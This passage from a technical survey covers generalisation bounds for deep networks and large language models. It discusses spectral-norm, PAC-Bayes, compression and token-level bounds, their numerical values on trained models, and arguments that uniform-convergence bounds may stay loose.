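This derivation shows how conservative the bound is. In the ten-layer example, the formula for σ allows noise of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per weight, when a typical weight is about 0.03. The divergence is then about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and reducing the added term to 0.1 takes about 4 × 10²¹ examples, this time with the constants included. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the covering bound is strictly better than theirs, and that other researchers had obtained much tighter PAC-Bayes bounds by computing the noise numerically.

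They also worked out when a norm-based bound of this kind could improve on counting labellings. Even in the most favourable case, where the product of norms is no larger than γ/r, each layer's Frobenius norm must be well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. In the ten-layer example, the Frobenius norm is about 32, while √(h/L) times the spectral norm is 20. Ignoring constants and logarithms, such layers would meet the condition only in networks with fewer than four of them. Deeper networks would need weight matrices that act mainly along a few directions.

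### Values on trained networks

Nagarajan measured the norms and compared the bounds on trained networks. A freshly initialised layer of width h has a spectral norm near 2 and a Frobenius norm near √h, and training changes neither much. Bounds that multiply spectral norms therefore grow roughly as 2^L with depth L. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir proved bounds they call size-independent, which avoid explicit dependence on depth and width, but these bounds multiply Frobenius norms, and the product is about 10¹⁵ for ten layers of 1,000 units.

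In one set of experiments, fully connected networks of various depths were trained on 4,096 MNIST images until at least 99 per cent of the images had a margin of 10. In networks only 40 units wide, the term containing the product of spectral norms reached values between 1,000 and 100,000, and it grew by a factor of 2.15 with each extra layer. These values leave out the sample size. Dividing them by √4,096 = 64 gives values between 16 and about 1,600, which are still vacuous. This conversion is rough, because the full bounds contain further factors for depth, width and the distance from the initial weights. Offsetting growth by a factor of 2.15 per layer would require 4.6 times as many examples for each added layer.

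The sample sizes calculated for the ten-layer example are probably too small, because the calculation assumes that the norms stay fixed as the training set grows. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite a finding that some common spectral-norm bounds get larger with more training data, while the measured error falls. In those cases the norms, relative to the margin, must grow faster than √n.

Most of the looseness comes from using the product of norms to estimate how much the network stretches its inputs. An input is stretched by the full product only if, at every layer, it lies in the direction that layer stretches most. Nagarajan found nothing close to this in a network with 11 layers of 1,280 units. At the tenth layer, the limit on output length given by the product of norms was at least 100 times the lengths he measured. Because the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training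 examples, making up for a hundredfold excess takes 10,000 times as many examples.

One remedy is to replace the product with quantities measured on the training data, but the bound must then also guarantee that these quantities stay small on new inputs. Nagarajan proved such a guarantee with PAC-Bayes methods. The earlier PAC-Bayes proof requires noise that is harmless on every input at once, whereas his requires only that, for most inputs, nearly all of the noise is harmless. Most of the terms in his bound lay between 1 and 100 and grew by a factor of 1.57 per layer instead of 2.15.

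However, the proof also requires every hidden unit to stay on the same side of its threshold when the noise is added. The bound therefore contains the reciprocal of the smallest input to any unit, and some inputs are very close to zero. This made the bound orders of magnitude larger than the older ones in shallow networks, and it was smaller only at a depth of 28. Leaving out the units with the smallest inputs reduced the values by orders of magnitude, but no theorem supports the reduced values, so they cannot serve as certificates.

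### Adapting the noise to the architecture

The earlier PAC-Bayes proof adds the same amount of noise to every weight, although some weights affect the output far more than others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the amount of noise vary. They describe the network's sensitivity with a matrix that bounds how far any permitted change to the weights can move the output. They then choose the noise that minimises an upper bound on the divergence, which puts less noise in sensitive directions and more in the others.

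Different sensitivity matrices give different bounds. The table shows what takes the place of the factor h ln(Lh) in the earlier PAC-Bayes bound.

| Assumed structure | Factor | Change to the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight treated alike within a layer | h² | none |
| Residual layers, which add their input to their output | h² | spectral norm plus 1 for each layer |
| Only as many sensitive directions as outputs | K, the number of outputs | none |
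| Convolution with wrap-around edges | K | norms of the filter's frequency components |
| Convolution without wrap-around edges | k, the size of the filter | norms of the filter itself |

The first version removes a logarithm of the depth but is looser than the older bound for wide networks, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. The third is clearly tighter. With ten outputs, it replaces a factor of about 9,200 in the ten-layer example with a factor of 10, which makes the bound about 30 times smaller. Ignoring constants, the number of examples needed for a gap of 0.1 falls from about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ to 2.6 × 10¹⁴, which is still far more than anyone has.

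Every version of the bound contains a product of norms over the layers. For residual networks, the researchers argue that the direct path from input to output prevents exponential growth with depth. Their formula supports this only if the norms are small. With a spectral norm of 2 in each of ten layers, the product is (1 + 2)¹⁰, or about 59,000, compared with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for an ordinary network. With a norm of 0.1, the residual network's product is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

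A team using the structured versions would also have to check that its network has the assumed structure. Otherwise, the bound holds only in its looser first form. For the version with K sensitive directions, this may be hard to establish, because the condition covers every possible input and the weight changes that matter for one image may differ from those that matter for another. Yi and colleagues state their results up to unspecified constants and compute no values for trained networks. They show that norm-based bounds can be much smaller than before, but not that any of them is now non-vacuous.

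### Linear heads on frozen features

The difficulties with the product of norms disappear when a team trains only the last layer. Suppose the team uses the same frozen network as before, which turns each input into 4,096 numbers. If it scales these feature vectors to length 1 and fits a linear rule with weights of length 1, the linear margin bound applies regardless of the network's depth or norms. At γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, bounding the gap at 0.1 takes about 45,000 examples, compared with about 3.5 million for the VC bound.

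The saving depends on the margins. At γ = 0.05, the number of examples needed rises to about 170,000, and below about γ = 0.011 the VC bound needs fewer. The margin bound also adds the gap to the training ramp loss, so a head that classifies nearly everything correctly but by narrow margins may get no useful limit on its error. Whether the certificate is useful therefore depends on how well the frozen features separate the classes, which the team can check on the training sample.

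The team can choose among several frozen networks if it includes them in the count. With 100,000 examples, 20 candidate networks and 100 possible margins, the total added at γ = 0.1 is 7.1 points instead of 6.7.

The spectral bound with a single layer applies when there are more than two classes. The spectral norm cancels, so C is the sum of the lengths of the classes' weight vectors, and we only have to restore the constants and logarithms. A reward model with a frozen body and a linear scoring layer has a similar structure, since its margin is the difference between two scores.

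The theorem requires the features to be independent of the sample. A large pretrained network may already have been trained on the team's examples, especially if they come from a public dataset, and may have memorised some of their labels. The theorem would then no longer apply, and the margins on those examples could be wider than on new ones. Whoever issues the certificate would have to know what data the network was trained on, or collect the sample after the network's training ended.

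## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

In the weighted union bound, the complexity term for a model h with weight P(h) is ln(1/P(h)), however many other models the class contains. Compression bounds use this bound with weights that favour models with short descriptions, and PAC-Bayes bounds extend it from single models to distributions over models. Most non-vacuous bounds for neural networks come from these two methods.

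### Prior, posterior and divergence

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two distributions over models. The *prior* P must be fixed before anyone sees the sample. The *posterior* Q can depend on the sample in any way, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound covers a classifier that draws a new model from Q for each prediction, so its training error and true error are averages over Q. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P:

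KL(Q‖P) = average, over models h drawn from Q, of ln( Q(h)/P(h) )

The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that are improbable under P. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². If the weights tolerate more noise, σ can be larger and the divergence smaller, as in the noisy-weights proof of the spectral bound.

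The PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every posterior at once:

kl( training error ‖ true error ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Here kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how surprising a share q of mistakes would be if the error rate were p. The upper limit on the true error is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a looser but more readable form, which David McAllester proved and Andreas Maurer tightened:

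true error ≤ training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The proof starts with a fixed model, for which the average of e^(n·kl) over samples is at most 2√n. Because the prior P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after also averaging over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^(n·kl) under P is then below 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. To move from P to Q, the proof bounds the average of any function f of the model under Q by KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Setting f to n·kl bounds the average of kl under Q. Because kl is convex, the kl between the averaged errors is no larger, which gives the bound.

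### Description length as a prior

If Q puts all its mass on one model, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is essentially the weighted union bound again. A compression bound takes the weights from a code. Suppose that someone decides in advance how to write models as strings of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of the string for h, the weights 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, and

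true error ≤ training error + √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The string can omit anything fixed beforehand, such as the architecture or the random seed for the initial weights.

For n = 1.2 million images, roughly the size of ImageNet, the added term falls below 1 only if the model can be described in fewer than 2n/ln 2 bits, which is about 3.5 million bits (433 kilobytes). A network with 25 million weights would have 0.14 bits per weight. Limiting the gap to 10 percentage points leaves about 35,000 bits (4.3 kilobytes) for the whole network.

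The kl form gives a tighter bound when the training error is low. If a model makes no training errors, its true error is at most 1 − 2^(−L/n), ignoring small terms, where L is the model's compressed size in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a model of 3.5 million bits, this bound is 87 per cent instead of 100. To bound the error at 10 per cent, the model could be no larger than about 182,000 bits.

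These bounds pass the random-label check. Random labels from k equally likely classes cannot be compressed, so a model that reproduces n of them takes about n log₂ k bits to describe. Putting that length into the formula gives an error bound of 1 − 1/k, the same as the error of random guessing.

### From MNIST to ImageNet

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied PAC-Bayes to a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 472,000 weights, and they trained it on 55,000 images. They centred the prior on the random initial weights. After ordinary training, they adjusted the posterior's centre and noise by gradient descent on the bound.

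The resulting divergence was about 5,100. The randomised network got 2.8 per cent of the training images wrong, and the kl form bounded its true error at 16.1 per cent. The square-root form would have given a bound of 24 per cent. Its error on test images was about 3.4 per cent. With random labels, the divergence rose to about 200,000 and the bound correctly became vacuous.

Bounding error on ImageNet proved much harder. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) pruned a small network, quantised it (stored each weight with fewer bits) and derived an upper bound of 96.5 per cent on its error. The bound is non-vacuous because guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, but it is too weak to justify relying on the classifier.

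Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks by restricting how training could change them. They fixed a random projection in advance and trained only a short vector w, which the projection turned into changes to all the weights, so only w had to be described. This lowered the upper bound on error to about 58 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the bound on ImageNet was still about 93.5 per cent.

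### Priors fitted to part of the data

Fitting the prior to data can give much lower bounds. The prior must be independent of the sample used to compute the bound, so a team can split its examples, fit the prior to one part and compute the bound on the other. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz et al., 2021) used such *data-dependent priors* to obtain error bounds of about 1.5 per cent on MNIST and 17 per cent on CIFAR-10. The 2022 compression paper obtained a bound of about 41 per cent on ImageNet in the same way.

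Bazinet and colleagues repeated both approaches and reported how much the posterior learned beyond the prior. They trained the prior on 20 per cent of the MNIST training data and 50 to 70 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data. The bounds hold with 99 per cent probability.

| Dataset | Method | Cost of learning after the prior | Test error, % | Limit on true error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PAC-Bayes | divergence of 4.68 | 0.82 | 2.28 |
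| MNIST | Compression | 0.04 kilobytes | 0.89 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | PAC-Bayes | divergence of 1.62 | 11.33 | 14.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compression | 0.03 kilobytes | 14.95 | 20.15 |

The values in the third column are tiny. With 10,000 examples left for the bound and δ = 0.01, a divergence of 1.62 puts the bound 2.4 points above the training error, and a divergence of zero would put it 2.2 points above. The posterior has hardly moved from the prior, so the second part of the data mainly tests the prior. For the compression method on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues found that the bound favoured updates that improved the pretrained network little or not at all.

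Nearly all of the learning happened where the bound does not apply, so these figures are poor evidence about why networks generalise. They are no weaker as certificates, but the labelled examples in the second part then serve much the same purpose as held-out data, so the relevant comparison is with an ordinary test on those examples.

### From the substitute to the original network

A PAC-Bayes limit applies to a randomised network and a compression limit to a compressed one, while a team usually wants to deploy the network it trained. Bazinet and colleagues connect the two by measuring how often they disagree. If the original f makes a mistake on some input, then either the substitute h makes a mistake there too or the two give different labels. Therefore

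true error of f ≤ true error of h + rate at which f and h disagree

Estimating the disagreement rate requires fresh inputs but no labels. An exact binomial upper limit on the rate is calculated from the number of disagreements on those inputs, and the two failure probabilities are added. The original network can have any architecture and training procedure.

On CIFAR-10, the original network had a test error of 5.84 per cent. The method gave upper bounds on its true error of 28.13 per cent with the PAC-Bayes substitute and 35.06 per cent with the compressed one. On MNIST, the test error was 0.50 per cent and the corresponding bounds were 4.83 and 3.45 per cent. A norm-based bound for the same networks was about 3 × 10⁸ per cent on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹ per cent on CIFAR-10.

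The CIFAR-10 network is more accurate than its substitutes but gets a worse certificate. The inequality counts every disagreement as a possible mistake by f, even when f is right and h is wrong. A substitute much less accurate than the original must disagree with it often, so the certificate cannot be tight.

Quantised copies stay closer to their originals. For two language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the upper bound on disagreement between the original and a 4-bit copy was about 2 per cent. A certificate for such a copy would therefore be only slightly looser when extended to the original. In this experiment, though, the copies were still too large to have non-vacuous compression bounds.

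### Language models, one document at a time

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The formulas above require a bounded loss, but this loss has no maximum because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a smoothing parameter α, the smoothed model gives each token the probability (1 − α) × (model's probability) + α/V. Its loss then varies by at most

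Δ = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α )

which multiplies the complexity term. With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, Δ is about 18 bits.

Tokens in the same text depend on one another, so the researchers treated each document as one example and its average loss per token as the loss. With 8 million documents, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the complexity term stays within 5 bits only if the model can be described in about 1.6 million bits. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, that is 0.013 bits per weight.

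Ordinary compression methods don't shrink language models enough to give non-vacuous bounds. A method called SubLoRA gave the first such bounds, including for some models with more than 800 million weights. It starts from random weights and writes the change in each selected weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. It generates those thin matrices from an even shorter trained vector, so only that vector and a random seed need encoding. However, the models with the best bounds wrote ungrammatical text, so nobody would have deployed them.

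### Language models, one token at a time

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents. For each token, take the loss that the model should expect given the preceding text and subtract the loss it actually incurs. Whatever the preceding text was, this difference is zero on average. A running sum of such differences is a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can stray in almost the same way that Hoeffding's inequality does for independent terms. For m tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ,

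average expected loss after the contexts in the sample ≤ average loss on the sample + Δ √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Here Δ can also vary from token to token, in which case the formula uses its root mean square.

A model with 7 billion weights stored at 2 bits each takes 14 billion bits to describe. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the bound is about 0.064, and multiplying it by 18 gives a complexity term of about 1.2 bits per token. Random guessing has a loss of about 15 bits per token. At 16 bits per weight, the complexity term would be 3.3 bits, so even the unquantised weights could have a non-vacuous bound on a sample this large, though the bound would still apply to the smoothed version of the model.

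The table shows bounds for published models that the researchers quantised after training or that others had already quantised. The GPT-2 bounds use a dataset of 9 billion tokens, and the LLaMA2 bounds use one of 1.2 trillion.

| Model | Limit on loss, bits per token | Loss from guessing | Limit on share of next tokens wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.82 |
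| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.19 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.50 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.50 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.85 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.26 |

A bound of 4.28 bits per token means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of at least 5 per cent on average (geometric mean). Within each family, the larger models fit the text better but have worse bounds. A quantised model's file size is proportional to its number of weights, and the longer description raises the bound by more than the better fit lowers it.

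Meta has not disclosed the training data for LLaMA2, but the bound holds whether or not the model had seen the sample before, provided the code was fixed in advance.

### The contexts that the bound covers

Unlike the document-level bound, the token-level bound does not cover contexts absent from the sample, such as a question a user has just typed. Its left-hand side averages only over contexts that occur in the sample, with a hypothetical new next token drawn after each one.

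Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the bound is still informative. Many contexts have many plausible continuations, particularly at the start of a sentence, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens merely by remembering which one came next. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights, using LLaMA2-7B to supply the new tokens. The estimates had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with the models' accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence that the quantity ranks models of one family sensibly, but it does not give the upper limit on loss for new contexts that a certificate needs.

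A comparison with Markov chains, which predict each token from counts of short sequences, shows that the bound reflects more than word frequencies. With one preceding token as context, the Markov chain has a slightly better bound than a compressed GPT-2 model, at 10.5 bits against 11.1. With four, the chain has to store so many counts that its bound rises to a vacuous 22.4 bits, while the GPT-2 model's falls to 7.9.

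The restriction to known contexts does little harm in some uses, such as antibody design. Biologists design antibodies by changing individual amino acids in existing sequences, and those sequences can be included in the sample. For an antibody sequence model with 94 million weights, the bound is 1.62 bits per amino acid, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

The LLaMA2 models fine-tuned for dialogue have worse generalisation bounds than the original models because fine-tuning made them worse at predicting ordinary web text. The loss used in these bounds does not measure whether the fine-tuned models give better answers.

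### Shorter codes for larger models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models that get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. This requires about 20 training tokens per weight, so the number of tokens grows in step with the size of the model. They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of the variance of the loss. In the form that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) give in *Requential Coding*, the loss in natural-logarithm units exceeds the training loss by at most

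C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C, where C = ( L(h) ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ) ) / D

D is the number of training tokens, Σ measures the variation of the loss, and K is a finite set whose size barely affects the bound. At 4 bits and 20 training tokens per weight, C is about 0.14. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound on the generalisation gap is at least 2.0 nats (2.9 bits), even if Σ is zero.

If every weight took 4 bits, C would not change with model size. Finzi and colleagues still predicted that the gap would shrink as models grew, because the loss varies less in larger models and quantisation damages them less. They also argued that the information a model absorbs grows more slowly than its number of weights. According to Qiu and colleagues, this last extrapolation depended on an estimate of description length that does not correspond to any code.

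Requential coding supplies a code. It describes a model, the *student*, by a recipe for training it:

1. The student generates numbered batches of text from its own predictions, using a random number generator that anyone can rerun.
2. A second model, the *teacher*, which is learning from real data, accepts one of these batches. The acceptance rule makes the accepted batch equivalent to a random draw from the teacher.
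3. The code records the number of the accepted batch, and the student trains on it.

Someone who has the student's initial weights and the recorded numbers can repeat the process without the teacher. Recording each number takes about as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student, which is small when the two already agree. The length of the code therefore doesn't grow with the number of weights or with the unpredictable details of the text.

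Qiu and colleagues reached about 1 bit per weight for compute-optimal models. In the formula above, this reduces C to about 0.035 and, again with Σ at zero, the gap to 0.6 units, or 0.9 bits. Their bounds on the loss were lower than those from 4-bit quantisation, even on the assumption that quantisation did not reduce accuracy. Both the number of bits per weight and the bound fell as the models grew. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass. After that, the model's description grew faster than the training loss fell.

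The certificate applies only to the student, not to the teacher or any model trained in the ordinary way. Computing the code length requires running the teacher and student together, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as normal training. Qiu and colleagues compute an upper limit on the code's expected length and show that the actual length stays close to the expected one. They do not produce the code itself, because finding the accepted batches could take prohibitively long.

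### Updates, prompts and judges

Other recent work encodes only what changes after pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The pretrained model is fixed before the sample of tasks is drawn, so the code has to describe only the update to its weights. Even so, with 10,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the update must fit in about 280 bits to guarantee a gap below 10 percentage points.

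A prompt is much shorter than a set of weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats the prompt as the thing learned and looks for priors that favour sensible prompts. For a prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, chosen for its performance on 10,000 examples, the bound adds 16.5 percentage points to the error measured on those examples if the prior weights all prompts equally. This falls to 8.8 points if a language model supplies the prior and gives each token of the chosen prompt a probability of about 5 per cent.

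*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies the theory to language models that evaluate other models' responses. Its version of the bound has an adjustable parameter that can be set after seeing the data, whereas earlier compression bounds of this type had to fix it in advance. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) describes a language model by the set of concepts it uses. If the model uses P of m available concepts, the logarithm of the number of possible sets is at most P ln(em/P), which replaces the description length. Like the disagreement method, it adds a measured penalty for replacing the original model with the simpler one. Anyone using the theorem as a certificate would also have to verify its two further assumptions for the model in question.

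### A claimed bound for unmodified networks

Than and Phan (2025), in the preprint *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to bound the error of a trained network without compressing it or substituting another for it. They divide the space of images into 200 regions, count the training images in each region and add a term calculated from these counts to the training error. They report non-vacuous bounds, each holding with probability at least 95 per cent, for 30 networks trained on ImageNet, some with over 600 million weights. For one large network with a measured error of 20.3 per cent, the lowest bound is 30.0 per cent.

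The added term does not depend on the network, so with the simplest choice of regions it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. The theorem requires an i.i.d. sample, a bounded loss and regions chosen independently of both the sample and the network. It explicitly allows the network to depend on the sample, and Than and Phan use the ImageNet training set as the sample.

The random-label check applies here because replacing the labels with random ones leaves the images, and so the counts, unchanged. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Inception V3 fitted 95.2 per cent of random ImageNet labels, a training error of 4.8 per cent. The formula would put its true error at no more than about 41 per cent, but the true error on random labels is 99.9 per cent. The theorem is false as stated, because it allows the bound to fail only 5 per cent of the time, and memorisation of random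 labels almost always succeeds.

The error in the proof seems to be in the step that compares the losses on the sample with the expected losses in each region. The proof conditions on the trained network and then treats the examples in a region as if they were still fresh draws from that region. They are not, because the network was fitted to them and therefore carries information about them. If the network memorised them, its average loss on them is zero, whatever its expected loss in the region.

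The step would be valid for a sample not used in training. But with 1.28 million such images, the number in ImageNet, Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 0.1 percentage points, so there would be no reason to use a bound that adds 36.65. Bazinet and colleagues included the bound as a baseline without questioning its validity. They called it almost trivial because it gave 86.6 per cent on MNIST and 90.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Than and Phan's limits for the 30 networks lie above the measured test errors, but their theorem does not guarantee any of these limits.

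## Why bounds for large networks stay loose

Compression and data-dependent priors have produced some non-vacuous bounds, but most bounds for large networks remain far above the measured error. These bounds may use a poor measure of complexity, such as a product of norms that greatly exaggerates how much a network stretches real inputs. If so, a better measure would tighten them. But if the problem is the form of the argument, no measure of complexity would help.

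### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first gave evidence that the norms are a poor choice. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on increasing amounts of MNIST data, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training once 99 per cent of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

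The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. As a result, the spectral bound and its PAC-Bayes counterpart grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of 4.8 or more. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

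A VC bound at least shrinks as data are added, because the number of parameters stays the same. Bounds that replace that number with norms may not, because the norms themselves depend on the sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that a deeper cause of looseness was the reliance on *uniform convergence*, which requires training error to be close to true error for every function in a class at once.

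### The flipped sample

To test this suspicion, they built a problem that a linear classifier learns almost perfectly. Each input has a few signal coordinates and many noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so it determines the label. The noise coordinates are D independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 32/D, unrelated to the label.

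Training takes one gradient step from zero, so the weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. When D is 1,000 times n, the margins are as follows.

| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0, give or take about 1 | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

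The noise in a new input is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so it rarely changes the prediction, and the true error is about 4 in 100,000. The weights include the noise from each training input, which adds that noise's squared length, about 32, to the input's margin. Reversing the sign of the noise while keeping the label makes this contribution negative, so the classifier gets every example in the "flipped" sample wrong.

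Because the noise is symmetric around zero, the flipped sample is exactly as probable as the original. This is what defeats uniform convergence:

1. A uniform bound may ignore a set of unrepresentative samples with total probability δ. It must hold on every remaining sample, for every model that training could return from any of them.
2. At most a share δ of samples are in the ignored set, and at most a share δ have their flipped versions in it. If δ is no more than 1/4, at least half of all samples remain together with their flipped versions.
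3. Almost all samples behave as in the table, so one of these pairs does too. The model trained on the original has a true error near 0 and an error of 100 per cent on the flipped sample.
4. The bound covers the difference between the two errors, so it must be close to 1.

Shrinking the class cannot help, because it already contains only models that training returns, each with a tiny true error. The linear margin bound is also loose here. At a margin of 36, it adds about 1.9 to the training loss at any sample size, because the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to √n.

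Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the training sets had n examples, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a sample as probable as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new sample. This result is experimental, whereas the linear one has a full proof. Neither rules out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

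### One-sided bounds and surrogates

Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that this failure is harmless for a guarantee of good performance. The flipped sample gives a good model a high sample error, but the guarantee only has to rule out models whose sample error is low and whose true error is high. A one-sided bound would be enough for that, and in the linear example it holds trivially because every model in the restricted class has a tiny true error. But a team could not use this bound as a certificate, because it would have to know the true errors to define the class.

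Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques control both directions and are hard to make one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated for one direction only, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

Another way out is to bound a different model. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained model h with a *surrogate* s that resembles it but belongs to a simpler class. On average over samples,

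gap of h = (true error of h − true error of s) + gap of s + (training error of s − training error of h)

Uniform convergence only has to handle the middle term. In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate with few parameters, so its generalisation gap is small. Both models have zero training error. The first term is then the 4 in 100,000 chance that noise overturns the signal on a new input.

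That chance was easy to calculate because the distribution of the noise is known. With real data, a team would have to estimate the first term another way, such as from disagreements on fresh unlabelled inputs, as Bazinet and colleagues do. Without such inputs or an assumption about the distribution, the surrogate may help explain why h generalises, but it does not certify h.

Negrea and colleagues also analyse linear regression with noisy labels. Their surrogate there is the model the same procedure would have returned if the labels had no noise. Nobody can compute it from real data, but it is useful in a proof.

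### Fitting noise without harm

Noisy labels make the problem harder. Suppose 10 per cent of labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random. A network that fits every label has a training error of zero, but its error on new data with the same noise is at least 10 per cent. A tight bound would have to account for those 10 points with something other than the training error.

*Benign overfitting* happens when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as the best possible model. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* when this happens for the *least-norm interpolator*, the shortest weight vector that fits every training example exactly. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

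The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. Let k be the smallest number such that the variances after the first k add up to at least bn times the largest of them, where b is a constant. The *effective rank* of these remaining directions is

R = (λ₍k+1₎ + λ₍k+2₎ + …)² / (λ₍k+1₎² + λ₍k+2₎² + …)

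which equals their number if they all have the same variance. Provided that k is small compared with n, the noise raises the expected error above the best achievable level by an amount proportional to

σ² ( k/n + n/R )

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k weights. The second is small if the noise can spread over far more than n weak directions, each of which hardly affects predictions. With one strong direction and 100n equally weak ones, the sum is 1/n + 1/100, so fitting the noise costs about 1 per cent of its variance, apart from a constant factor. The total variance must also be small compared with n, or the least-norm rule will lose part of the signal.

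These conditions can be narrow. If the inputs have infinitely many directions and the variance along the kth direction falls as 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. Benign overfitting also generally fails when the average outcome is not a linear function of the inputs, according to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022). *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the theory as far less developed outside linear regression, even for linear classifiers.

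The formula is hard to use as a certificate in practice because it requires the true variances, which are hard to estimate from the sample precisely when overfitting is benign. Bartlett and Long note that in this case nearly all the variances measured on the sample are within a constant factor of one another, whatever the true variances are.

### Least-norm models that look alike

Bartlett and Long asked whether a bound could work without knowledge of the distribution. They considered bounds on excess error that use only the fitted model, the sample size n and the allowed failure probability δ, hold for a broad set of distributions, and do not get much worse as data are added. They proved that for some ordinary distributions with normally distributed inputs, the least-norm interpolator's excess error falls at least as fast as 1/√n, but for most sample sizes such a bound stays above a fixed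 constant at least half the time.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, inputs come from a finite list only a few times longer than the sample. Many inputs then appear in the sample exactly once, and the model reproduces their noisy labels. When such an input comes up again with fresh noise, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance, so the model performs badly. In the second, inputs come from a continuous distribution. They never recur, and the memorised noise adds almost nothing to the model's error.

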